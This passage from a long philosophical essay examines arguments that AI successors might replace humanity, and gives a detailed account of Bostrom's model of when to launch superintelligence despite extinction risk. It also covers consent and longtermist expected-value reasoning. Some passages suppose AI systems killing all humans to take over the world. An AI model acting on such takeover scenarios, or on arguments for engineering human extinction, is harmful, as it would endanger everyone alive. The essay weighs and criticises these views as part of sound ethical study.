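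Glannon also wondered whether heirs designed to make the right choices would lack the "freedom to fall", and whether this would make them superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that the heirs would be fallible. They would start without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies, but they would need freedom to cope with a changing environment, and nobody could predict what society they would build. Finally, Glannon argued that there is no neutral standpoint from which to call the heirs better. Lavazza and Vilaça agree, but think humans have made moral progress without one.

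### The charge of digital eugenics

Torres uses the term "digital eugenics" for the aim of doing away with biology, either by uploading human minds or by building separate AIs to replace us. In a footnote to another article, Torres applied the term to Lavazza and Vilaça's paper. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, replies that the label is false by Torres's own definition, because the earlier paper is about what people should do if extinction is imminent and irreversible, and never calls the elimination of biological life desirable. He also objects that calling a view eugenic discredits it before anyone has examined the argument.

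Vilaça is right about the definition. In one passage of their 2024 paper, Lavazza and Vilaça do imagine replacing people with conscious machines to create a more just and less violent society, and they contrast this with the case in which humanity is clearly at risk. But they set the idea aside as technically out of reach and ethically controversial. The word "eugenics" fits their proposal for selecting heirs better than their view of extinction. Letting an authority decide whose traits will continue, and perhaps leave out criminals, raises the old question of who may judge which people are fit to have successors. That is a serious objection to the algorithm, but it isn't evidence that Lavazza and Vilaça want humanity to end.

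Vilaça also thinks superintelligence is a "charismatic" threat, which attracts so much attention that people may neglect dangers for which there is better evidence. This would be a reason to spend less time on Torres's scenarios, but it doesn't affect how bad they would be.

### Replacement as an improvement

Lavazza and Vilaça regard extinction as a tragedy, but other writers have thought that replacing humanity with AI could be desirable even if humanity could survive. Erler names the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote *Mind Children* (1988), and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as earlier advocates. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives a philosophical argument for it.

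Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human vices. He then appeals to the principle, which many people accept, that it is wrong to benefit ourselves a little by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who those future people are. Shiller thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we should make future generations much better off when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. If our choice determines who will exist, choosing the worse future doesn't make any particular person worse off, so what makes the choice wrong must be that this future has less wellbeing than the alternative. That is equally a reason to choose the future with more wellbeing.

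The next step is that humans and artificial beings would need the same resources. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the Earth could support either 10 billion humans with a wellbeing of 60 each or 20 billion artificial beings with a wellbeing of 90 each. The artificial population would have three times as much total wellbeing. Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave the resources to them.

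He says only that replacement would be the good and decent thing to do, and leaves open whether it would be a duty. He doesn't mean that anyone should use force, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having biological children. Humans could die out over several generations, and the last of them would have their artificial offspring for company.

Shiller's argument doesn't require the total view. With these invented numbers, each artificial being is also better off than each human, so the conclusion would hold even if the two populations were equally large. Someone who agrees with Frick that wellbeing matters only if somebody exists would still have a reason to prefer the better-off population, just as Clare has a reason to wait for a healthier child.

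Shiller answers three objections:

- Imperfections may give human lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections would improve their lives, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to design new beings than to repair bodies that evolution didn't make for repair, and humans would still need a great deal of food and land.
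- Humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial beings could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that people could keep a few small human communities going.

This last reply weakens his conclusion, because humans are not extinct in the strict sense if small communities remain. If a million people remained out of ten billion, they would use about a ten-thousandth of the resources that humanity would otherwise need. Ending the species would add almost nothing to the artificial population. At most, the argument supports a much smaller human population, and anyone who gives even slight weight to the survival of the species has a reason to preserve that population.

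A planned end to humanity may also harm living people more than Shiller thinks. If Scheffler is right about how much people depend on those who will come after them, they could find it very painful. Danaher suggests in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial offspring could help, because human-like lives that continue after our own could give our lives more meaning. That would be a reason to create them, but not a reason for humans to disappear.

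Shiller admits that readers may find his conclusion so implausible that they would rather reject one of his premises. They could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, insist that human value is irreplaceable, or say that we owe little to future generations. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know whether we had created artificial minds, but warns that anyone who relies on this doubt may have to reconsider as the science improves.

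### Advocates and opponents in the AI industry

Similar ideas have influential supporters. According to Torres, Google's co-founder Larry Page has called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. His interview for The Trajectory with Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

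On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean AI should replace our species, and that Marcus called the post terrifying. Musk's comparison makes humanity sound like a preliminary stage, but he didn't say that it must disappear.

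In a 2017 essay, Sam Altman used the same image to describe a fate that humans could avoid by merging with machines. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, in The Nation, contrasts that essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools to help people, "not entities to replace them".

The term "AI successionism" usually refers to the view that AIs separate from humans should inherit the world. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term hides a disagreement among people who expect our species to give way to something else. Some reject successionism because they want the successors to be transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds. Others want biological humans to live alongside the new beings. Torres thinks this is unrealistic, because the new beings would regard us as useless and in the way. Torres may be right,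 but people who sincerely hope for coexistence don't favour extinction just because they misjudge how likely coexistence is.

*Why I am not a successionist* objects to replacement even by morally good machines. It contrasts our descendants, who would come from us as we came from apes, with an imaginary case in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The essay accepts, as Lavazza and Vilaça do, that a worthy AI successor is worth building if extinction is nearly inevitable, but it denies that people should choose a successor on the grounds that it would be better than us.

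*The Memetics of AI Successionism* tries to explain the appeal of such views. People who build a technology that might end humanity have a conflict to resolve, and the idea that humans are cruel and irrational makes the prospect seem less tragic. If this is correct, that is a reason for suspicion when developers find the arguments convincing. But Shiller's premises could still be true even if people have other motives for believing them.

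### Three worlds without humans

Whether AI successors would make up for our absence depends on what they are like and on why one thinks extinction is bad. In three hypothetical worlds, humans have died out peacefully after a natural infection made everyone infertile. In the first, an unconscious optimiser covers the Earth with factories. In the second, conscious machines flourish but care about things that no human would understand. In the third, machines copy particular people so closely that those people's friends could not have told them apart.

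| View | Unconscious optimiser | Conscious machines with alien values | Copies of particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Human absence is no loss | Human absence is no loss | No loss, and some people may have survived |
| Total view | Nearly all value is lost | No loss if the machines have at least as much wellbeing | As for the alien machines, if the copies are conscious |
| Frick: humanity has final value | Humanity is lost | Humanity is lost | The species is lost, but perhaps not the civilisation |
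| Scheffler: what we value should last | Lost | Mostly lost | Much of it may last |
| Jonas: responsible life must remain possible | Lost | Remains if the machines can be responsible | Remains if the copies can be responsible |
| Benatar: coming into existence is a harm | Better than humans continuing | Harms every machine that ever feels pain | Harms every new being that ever feels pain |

The total view's verdict depends most heavily on whether the machines are conscious. Suppose humanity would otherwise have had 100 trillion more lives with a wellbeing of 50 each, and the alien machines will have 300 trillion with a wellbeing of 60. If the machines are conscious, their future is worth 3.6 times as much as ours. If they aren't, most people would say their future has no value. Erler notes, however, that some philosophers think knowledge, achievement or satisfied desires can be good for someone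 apart from any experience, and they might find some wellbeing even in an unconscious machine.

Benatar's verdict changes in the opposite direction. He wouldn't object to an unconscious optimiser for the machine's sake, but he would object to creating conscious beings who suffer at all. An equivalence theorist thinks our absence is no loss in any of the three worlds, although she would care about machines that were in pain. Frick's reason to preserve humanity would remain even if other conscious beings were happy, just as a thriving population of lions doesn't make up for the extinction of tigers.

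Machines that share none of our values might seem a poor replacement for us, even if they are happy. Forethought, a research organisation, considers a similar worry about AIs that pursue what is objectively good. It replies that values would change enormously over long periods anyway, so a strange future isn't a drawback specific to handing over to AI. It also suggests a bargain in which our region of space is run according to present values and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. The first reply is weaker if it matters how values change. Our descendants might come to reject everything we care about, but they could do so for reasons that each generation had considered, whereas the machines might never have shared our values.

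On a common theory of personal identity, a person continues to exist as long as enough memories, beliefs and other mental states connect her to her earlier self. Erler points out that if unconscious machines can have such states, a person might survive as an unconscious copy, although he doubts both the theory and the value of surviving in that form. If the copies were conscious and were the same people as the originals, those people would have outlived their species, an outcome Erler calls "benign" extinction.

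Torres argues that no upload could be you. A computer could run two copies of your mind, and if both were you, destroying one would leave you both alive and dead. This shows that two separate copies can't both be you. A single copy still might be, although the fact that someone could always make another is a reason for doubt. If Torres is right, a conscious copy of Josie is a new person with Josie's memories. This makes no difference on the total view, since the copy's happiness counts equally either way, but it matters greatly to Josie, because she would not survive by being copied.

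### Finding out whether a machine is conscious

Since so many verdicts depend on consciousness, people would want to test for it before handing the world over to AI. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner. It involves asking a machine, for example, whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical parts, and how it understands reincarnation or swapping bodies. They concede that advanced language models could easily pass unless their training prevented it. People have written a lot about souls and the afterlife, and a model that has learned from this writing can discuss them whether or not it feels anything.

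Shiller argues indirectly that a machine could have experiences. If artificial parts can do everything that neurons do, and neurons control how we act, then a machine with the right structure would act as we do. We believe that other animals have experiences partly because they behave like us as a result of similar processes. But current AI systems learned to sound like people by training on what people wrote, so their resemblance to us is much weaker evidence of experience than an animal's.

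Someone who maximises expected wellbeing might not wait for certainty. With the figures above, she would prefer the alien machines to humanity if she thought there was more than a 28 per cent chance that they were conscious (100 divided by 3.6), even if she thought they probably were not. If they were not conscious, all the value would be lost and nobody would be left to notice the mistake. This is a strong reason to wait, since humans can keep studying the question if they survive.

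If AI heirs are insurance against human extinction, as Lavazza and Vilaça propose, the alternative to them is an empty world, so even a small chance that they would be conscious counts in favour of creating them. This holds only if conscious heirs would be happy. If they might be miserable, creating them could be worse than leaving nobody.

### When the successors have killed us

The example so far involves no killing, but suppose the alien machines murdered eight billion people to make room for themselves. If each death removed 50 units of wellbeing, the total loss would be 0.4 trillion units. The machines' future contains 13,000 trillion more units than ours, which is over 30,000 times that loss. A total utilitarian who judges acts only by their results would have to approve of the killing. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed can accept that the result contains more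 wellbeing and still condemn the killing. Shiller himself rules out imposing replacement on people who don't want it.

Even Yudkowsky, the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, has said that he would ultimately sacrifice humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to create superintelligences who cared about one another and enjoyed life. These conditions are demanding, and he fears that the AI we are likely to get would be nothing like that.

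A commenter in the forum discussion *Unpicking extinction* finds it hard to regard anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor, but sees nothing obviously bad in humanity gradually turning into something else. His judgment of murderers seems right for the machines that did the killing, but it doesn't settle the value of the world they leave. Machines built a thousand years later would have killed nobody, and their happiness would be as real as that of a conqueror's great-grandchildren.

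If an AI killed humanity, that would be evidence about the kind of world it would create. A system that destroys eight billion conscious beings because they are in its way may treat conscious machines no better. *A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin* adds that the ability to destroy civilisation, which humans have had for decades, is not evidence of the ability to build one. An AI might kill everyone and then fail to keep itself running, which would leave no successors, just as if an asteroid had caused the extinction.

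## Whether people alive today should accept the gamble

Someone who thinks no AI successor could make up for the loss of humanity may still have a personal reason to want superintelligence, because it might cure the diseases that will otherwise kill her. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking if we counted only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves future generations, digital minds and several more unusual considerations for later work.

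Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The operation might kill her, but without it she can expect to live only a few more months. About 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. That is true of everyone now alive, but without superintelligence they would die one by one over about a century and leave descendants, so the two outcomes seem alike only to someone who is already disregarding future generations.

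### The break-even risk

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Someone who faced that risk every year would live about 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

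If *p* is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk, *p*, is about 97 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, people could expect to live another 700 years on average, instead of 40. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent (1 − 40/60).

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it could be highly misleading to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable based on this calculation. The calculation covers only life expectancy, not how the benefits are distributed or whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fiftieth. His own abstract encourages this misreading, though, by saying that from the standpoint of existing people even high probabilities of catastrophe "are often worth accepting".

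### How long to wait

People could also launch the system later. Delay gives researchers time to make it safer, but some people would die before they could benefit. Bostrom models this by assuming that each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any year before the launch, and that safety research reduces the risk of extinction by a fixed fraction each year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts it by five percentage points. Each person also has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but they miss the long life as a result only if the launch would have succeeded, so the chance of missing it this way is about 1.25 per cent. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 10 per cent, another year cuts it by only one point, while the chance of missing the long life by waiting is about 2.25 per cent, so it is better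 to launch.

In general, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. With death rates of 0.025 and 0.0007 and a decline of a tenth a year (*r* = 0.105), the threshold is about 19 per cent. It takes 9.4 years to get there from 50 per cent, and eight months from 20 per cent.

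Very slow safety progress is therefore a reason to hurry. If a 50 per cent risk fell by only 1 per cent of its value each year, it would be best to deploy the technology immediately, because more people would die during the wait than the added safety would save on average. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, since the safety work is soon done. The best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

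The first of Bostrom's three refinements is discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. People therefore have much less to gain from success, and the best date usually moves later.

The second refinement is to account for quality of life. If life after a successful launch would be twice as good, people have more to gain, and the best date moves earlier. If it would be far better, discounting also favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

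The third is that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses a curve, based on health economics research, in which twice as much life is only about 1.67 times as valuable. People who value extra years this way would be more cautious about the gamble.

The table adds the refinements one at a time. The second column gives the break-even risk if people must launch now or never, and the others give the best delay if the risk falls by a tenth each year.

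| What the model includes | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| And a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra life | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

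The figure of 97 per cent therefore no longer holds after Bostrom's refinements. But in the last version, if the risk starts at 50 or 80 per cent, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

The best delay also depends heavily on how fast safety improves. If a risk of 50 per cent fell by only 1 per cent of its value a year, the best delays in the four versions would be zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years. Nobody has measured the real rate, so people who agreed on everything else could still disagree by decades about how long to wait.

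### The old, the young and the worse off

People's interests also conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. Suppose again that a 50 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, and that a successful launch would give everyone the same 1,400 years. By the simplest formula, someone who can expect to live ten more years does best if the launch comes in about four months, while for someone who can expect 60 more years the best time is nearly 13 years away.

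Bostrom thinks people who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier date, since they have less to lose and more to gain. If policy gives extra weight to the worse off, as many theories of social welfare do, the best date for society moves earlier.

The "full cup" view of lifespan has the opposite effect. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer adds little. Success is then worth less, and a failed launch harms the young most, because they have not yet had their 70 years. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it did not measure how much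 they would value another thousand years.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

The risk may not fall at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once people can build a superintelligence, because researchers can then examine the actual system and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow later, as the easy improvements run out. A pause would therefore be most valuable just before full deployment.

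In one of his scenarios, that capability is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 per cent a year. Once the capability arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months, 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. The first 16 months of a pause would cut the risk nearly in half, and the next five years would cut what remained by less than a quarter. If the risk is 50 per cent today, the best pause lasts 16 months.

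Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could bring the capability forward. In the same scenario, the best plan is to obtain it immediately and then pause for 16 months. They would launch five years sooner, but the risk would be about 26 per cent instead of 20, because they would have skipped five years of research. The model assumes that the pause would be just as productive without that research, which seems optimistic, because researchers with five years' less preparation might well learn more slowly from the system.

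He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis alone does not support any particular policy. A pause could go wrong in many ways. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse a later one. It could push AI development into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban. If hardware kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast afterwards.

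Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. But he notes that any lead today is a few months, which is too short for the 16-month pause in his scenario. A pause that long would require competitors to agree or governments to act, which he considers riskier.

### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that utilitarians should try to make technology as safe as possible rather than develop it as fast as possible, even though every year of delay in settling the universe loses a vast number of happy lives.

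Suppose a good future would last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. Delaying it by a year would lose a billionth of the total value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth, which is as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Even a cut of a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years.

Both papers compare what people lose by waiting with how much waiting raises the probability of success. If only existing people count, a year's delay loses about 2.5 per cent of what is at stake, because that is the share of them who die each year. If all possible future people count, it loses a billionth. When the risk in the simple timing model starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, changing only whose interests count lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 160 years. By then the risk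 would be about one in 100 million.

A delay of 160 years would be too long if something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If the chance of extinction from other causes were 0.1 per cent a year, the best delay would be about 29 years, and the risk at launch would be just under 1 per cent. Even people who care only about the long future would then want to launch eventually, but at a far lower risk than most of the risks considered in Bostrom's later paper.

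Bostrom has not renounced his earlier view. In the online discussion he says he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. Giving even a little weight to future generations makes a large difference, as one commenter showed by rerunning the simplest model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who might come after them. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, they would wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would be 1,008 years instead of 1,120. The risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

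### Whether everyone would receive the benefits

Several commenters doubt the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom admits that he picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy could rise even at quite high levels of risk. He adds that in the later models even a lifespan of a billion years would not always make an immediate launch best. This is a fair reply, because discounting gives distant centuries very little weight.

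Unequal access is a more serious problem. The simple model assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets a long life. One commenter imagines that only 3,000 billionaires do. Average life expectancy would then rise by only about 0.0005 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 per cent to about one in 78,000. The case is extreme, but it shows that the result depends on politics as well as medicine. Another commenter fears that whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If success could be worse than death for many people, the model is wrong to count every outcome without extinction as a gain.

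Critics note that there may also be other ways to live longer, such as ordinary research on ageing and cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would make it better to wait. In his example, a treatment slows age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, and waiting 50 years for superintelligence then carries a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. He thinks such treatments would probably take a long time to reach most of the world, but he never estimates how likely they are, so his main results give that possibility no weight.

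### What else people want

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's interests almost entirely by the length and quality of their own lives, when most people also care about what happens to others. Jan Kulveit, who wrote about gradual disempowerment, makes a similar point in the online discussion, saying that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end.

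Bostrom thinks people's wishes for their relatives may roughly cancel out. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have more years to lose, but they might want an earlier one to save her. That may be right for relatives who are already alive. But the wish that humanity should continue doesn't cancel out, because hardly anyone wishes as strongly that it should stop. Many young people also hope to have children, and the model gives no weight to that hope.

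Bostrom replies that the wish for the world to go on belongs in an analysis of existential risk, which he set aside. He adds that governments spend much less on problems such as nuclear waste than on amenities for the present population. This suggests that people care less about distant generations than about themselves, but not that they don't care at all. Many of his dates are several years too early for someone who would give up even a tenth of her life expectancy to keep humanity going, even if only the interests of people now alive count.

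### Consent

A heart patient who chooses to have an operation risks only her own life, whereas launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who had refused.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and asks the family in his cab whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save them five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing them all. Any sane family would refuse. A cure for ageing is worth far more than five minutes, so the example leaves open whether a larger benefit could justify the risk. But the driver does ask his passengers, and Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes as a minimum the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

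In reply to a related complaint from Kulveit, Bostrom said that a patient may make the final decision and still want someone to analyse the options first. Analysis of this kind could also inform choices about superintelligence, whoever ought to make them. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether a company may act on the result.

If a launch improved everyone's prospects, each person would have some reason to agree to it, as people do when they accept a vaccine that carries a small risk. But the same launch date would not suit everyone. A 25-year-old could reasonably object to a launch timed for people with ten years to live, and a majority vote would not remove her objection. Consent would also have to be informed. A surgeon can tell a patient how often an operation has failed, but published estimates of the probability of extinction from AI range from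 under 1 per cent to well over half.

People who are dying could object that a ban might deny them their only chance of survival. Their objection deserves weight, but a claim to treatment normally has limits when the treatment endangers others. For example, a hospital may refuse a transplant that could start a pandemic, even if the patient will die without it.

Another commenter shows how much the life-expectancy calculation leaves out by describing a system that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Average life expectancy would be 42 years, so launching it would be justified on this calculation, yet nearly everyone would call it mass murder. Bostrom answers that a planned killing may differ morally from letting a risky technology advance, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies rely on considerations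 outside the calculation. Someone who cares about humanity's survival might add that the certain massacre is in one way better than the gamble, because 240 million people would remain.

### How much safety delay would buy

Bostrom's model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Its yearly death rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. With the actual death rate, the highest AI risk at which it is best to launch today falls from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is several years instead of eight months. The threshold would rise again as the present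 population aged.

Critics also dispute Bostrom's account of a pause. One commenter says many of the dangers he lists are dangers of a failed pause, in which some countries cheat or hardware keeps improving. In the commenter's view, a successful pause would also cover hardware and algorithms, and would end only when there was wide agreement that it was safe to continue. Others think people could use the time to develop narrower AI tools or improve human intelligence, and so make a wiser decision later.

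These possibilities strengthen the case for delay, but critics can't assume that the pause will succeed. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the risk from 20 to 5 per cent if countries kept to it, but raise the risk to 30 per cent if they cheated and the work moved into secret military programmes. The pause would reduce the expected risk only if its chance of success were above 40 per cent. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could fail gives reasons to doubt that the chance is that high, and his critics answer most of them by proposing a stricter agreement, which would be harder to reach.

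## From probability and badness to priority: the expected-value argument

A pause in AI development would compete for money and political effort with malaria treatment, schools and everything else a society could pay for. Philosophers and economists often compare such options by expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. For extinction, the formula is:

worth of a prevention effort = cut in the probability of extinction × value of the future that extinction would destroy

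Lowering the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.9 per cent is worth eight million lives if only people now alive count. If we also include Newberry's cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives, and count each as much as a life saved, it is worth 100 billion lives.

With so much at stake, even a tiny reduction in the risk looks decisive. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if there will be 100 trillion future lives, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a million lives. They think any reasonable person should expect at least 10^24 future lives, and at that number the same reduction would be worth ten quadrillion.

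### Strong longtermism

These sums support the view that Greaves and MacAskill call strong longtermism. It concerns the most important decisions people face today, by which they mean how a society or a person should spend money to do good, and which career to choose. According to strong longtermism, every option in these decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future here begins about a century from now.

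For the near future, their benchmark is giving out bed nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000. For the far future, one of their examples is research and policy work on AI safety. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, a figure they consider very low, and estimate that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that risk by 1 per cent, or one in 100,000 in absolute terms. With 100 trillion lives to come, the spending would save a billion lives in expectation at a dollar each, making it 4,000 times as cost-effective as bed nets. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, it would save 80,000 lives in expectation at $12,500 each, and bed nets would be about three times as cost-effective.

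On this cautious count of future lives, Greaves and MacAskill estimate that further asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both do worse than bed nets, and only the AI work does better. But the evidence for the AI figures is the weakest. They say there is no hard quantitative evidence of how much good such work does, so the one-in-a-hundred figure is their own judgement. If the chance of catastrophe and the share of catastrophes prevented were both one in 100,000, each life saved would cost $100,000. They think it would be unreasonable to believe both figures are that low, though they admit the point is contentious.

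They also argue that people ought to act on these comparisons. When the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly small, people ought to choose an option close to the best. These conditions usually hold for someone choosing a charity, but they may not hold for a government deciding whether to raise taxes for this purpose, because the sacrifice could be large.

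### Why high risk is not enough

The calculation so far assumes that humanity will have a long future if it escapes this danger. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, points out that many people who want to prioritize reducing the risk also think it is very high. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century is as dangerous, then even if humanity escapes one catastrophe, another will probably follow before long.

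Thorstad's simplest model gives each century that humanity survives the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that people can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, but can't affect later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. If humanity does get through, it has this century and an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* afterwards, which add up to *v*/*r*. The effort is therefore worth

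*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The risk cancels out, so cutting it by a tenth is worth the same whatever its level. If *r* is 20 per cent, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century. If *r* is 2 per cent, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. The comparison is even worse for pessimists if the cuts are equal in percentage points, since a cut of the same size is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

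At 11 billion lives per century, a tenth of a century is still 1.1 billion lives. But the AI safety programme would no longer be thousands of times better than bed nets. If the total extinction risk from all dangers were a constant 20 per cent per century, the programme's risk reduction of one in 100,000 would save about 550,000 lives, at roughly $1,800 each. That is about twice as good as bed nets, and a small error in any of the estimates could put bed nets ahead.

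Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to the pessimist. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5 centuries. In the simplest model, even lowering the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

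In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a parallel result in economics. Parents can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but this doesn't protect against human extinction. The risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, and the greater the risk, the less reason they have to invest in avoiding it. Unlike Thorstad's result, theirs is about people's incentives rather than what would do the most good.

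### A time of perils

The pessimist's best reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that extinction risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every century after that. Surviving this century then gives humanity an expected 10,000 more centuries, instead of the five it would give if the risk stayed at 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, so it is worth 200 expected centuries, 2,000 times as much as it would be under constant risk.

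The table shows the value, in centuries, of the same cut under different versions of the hypothesis. The figures for a dangerous period of one century come from applying Thorstad's formula, and the rest are his own.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
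| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 | 0.1 |

The expected-value argument works only if the dangerous period is short, because humanity must survive all of it to have a long future. Thorstad compares two people who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first can expect a long life after the weekend, so she should do a great deal to survive Saturday. The second will almost certainly be dead by the end of the year whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

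If the danger ends after this century, a high risk today is a reason to give reducing it priority. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth 200 centuries, while cutting a 2 per cent risk by a tenth would be worth only 20. The case for priority therefore depends on evidence both that this century is dangerous and that later ones will be safe.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect safety and finds each too weak. The first is that humanity will become wiser. Ord hopes it will develop virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad replies that even perfect unity would have a limited effect. If all countries merged into one, a government that now represents 5 per cent of the world's population would have a stake in survival only 20 times as large, and for India and China the factor would be less than seven. The pessimist needs risk to fall by a much larger factor.

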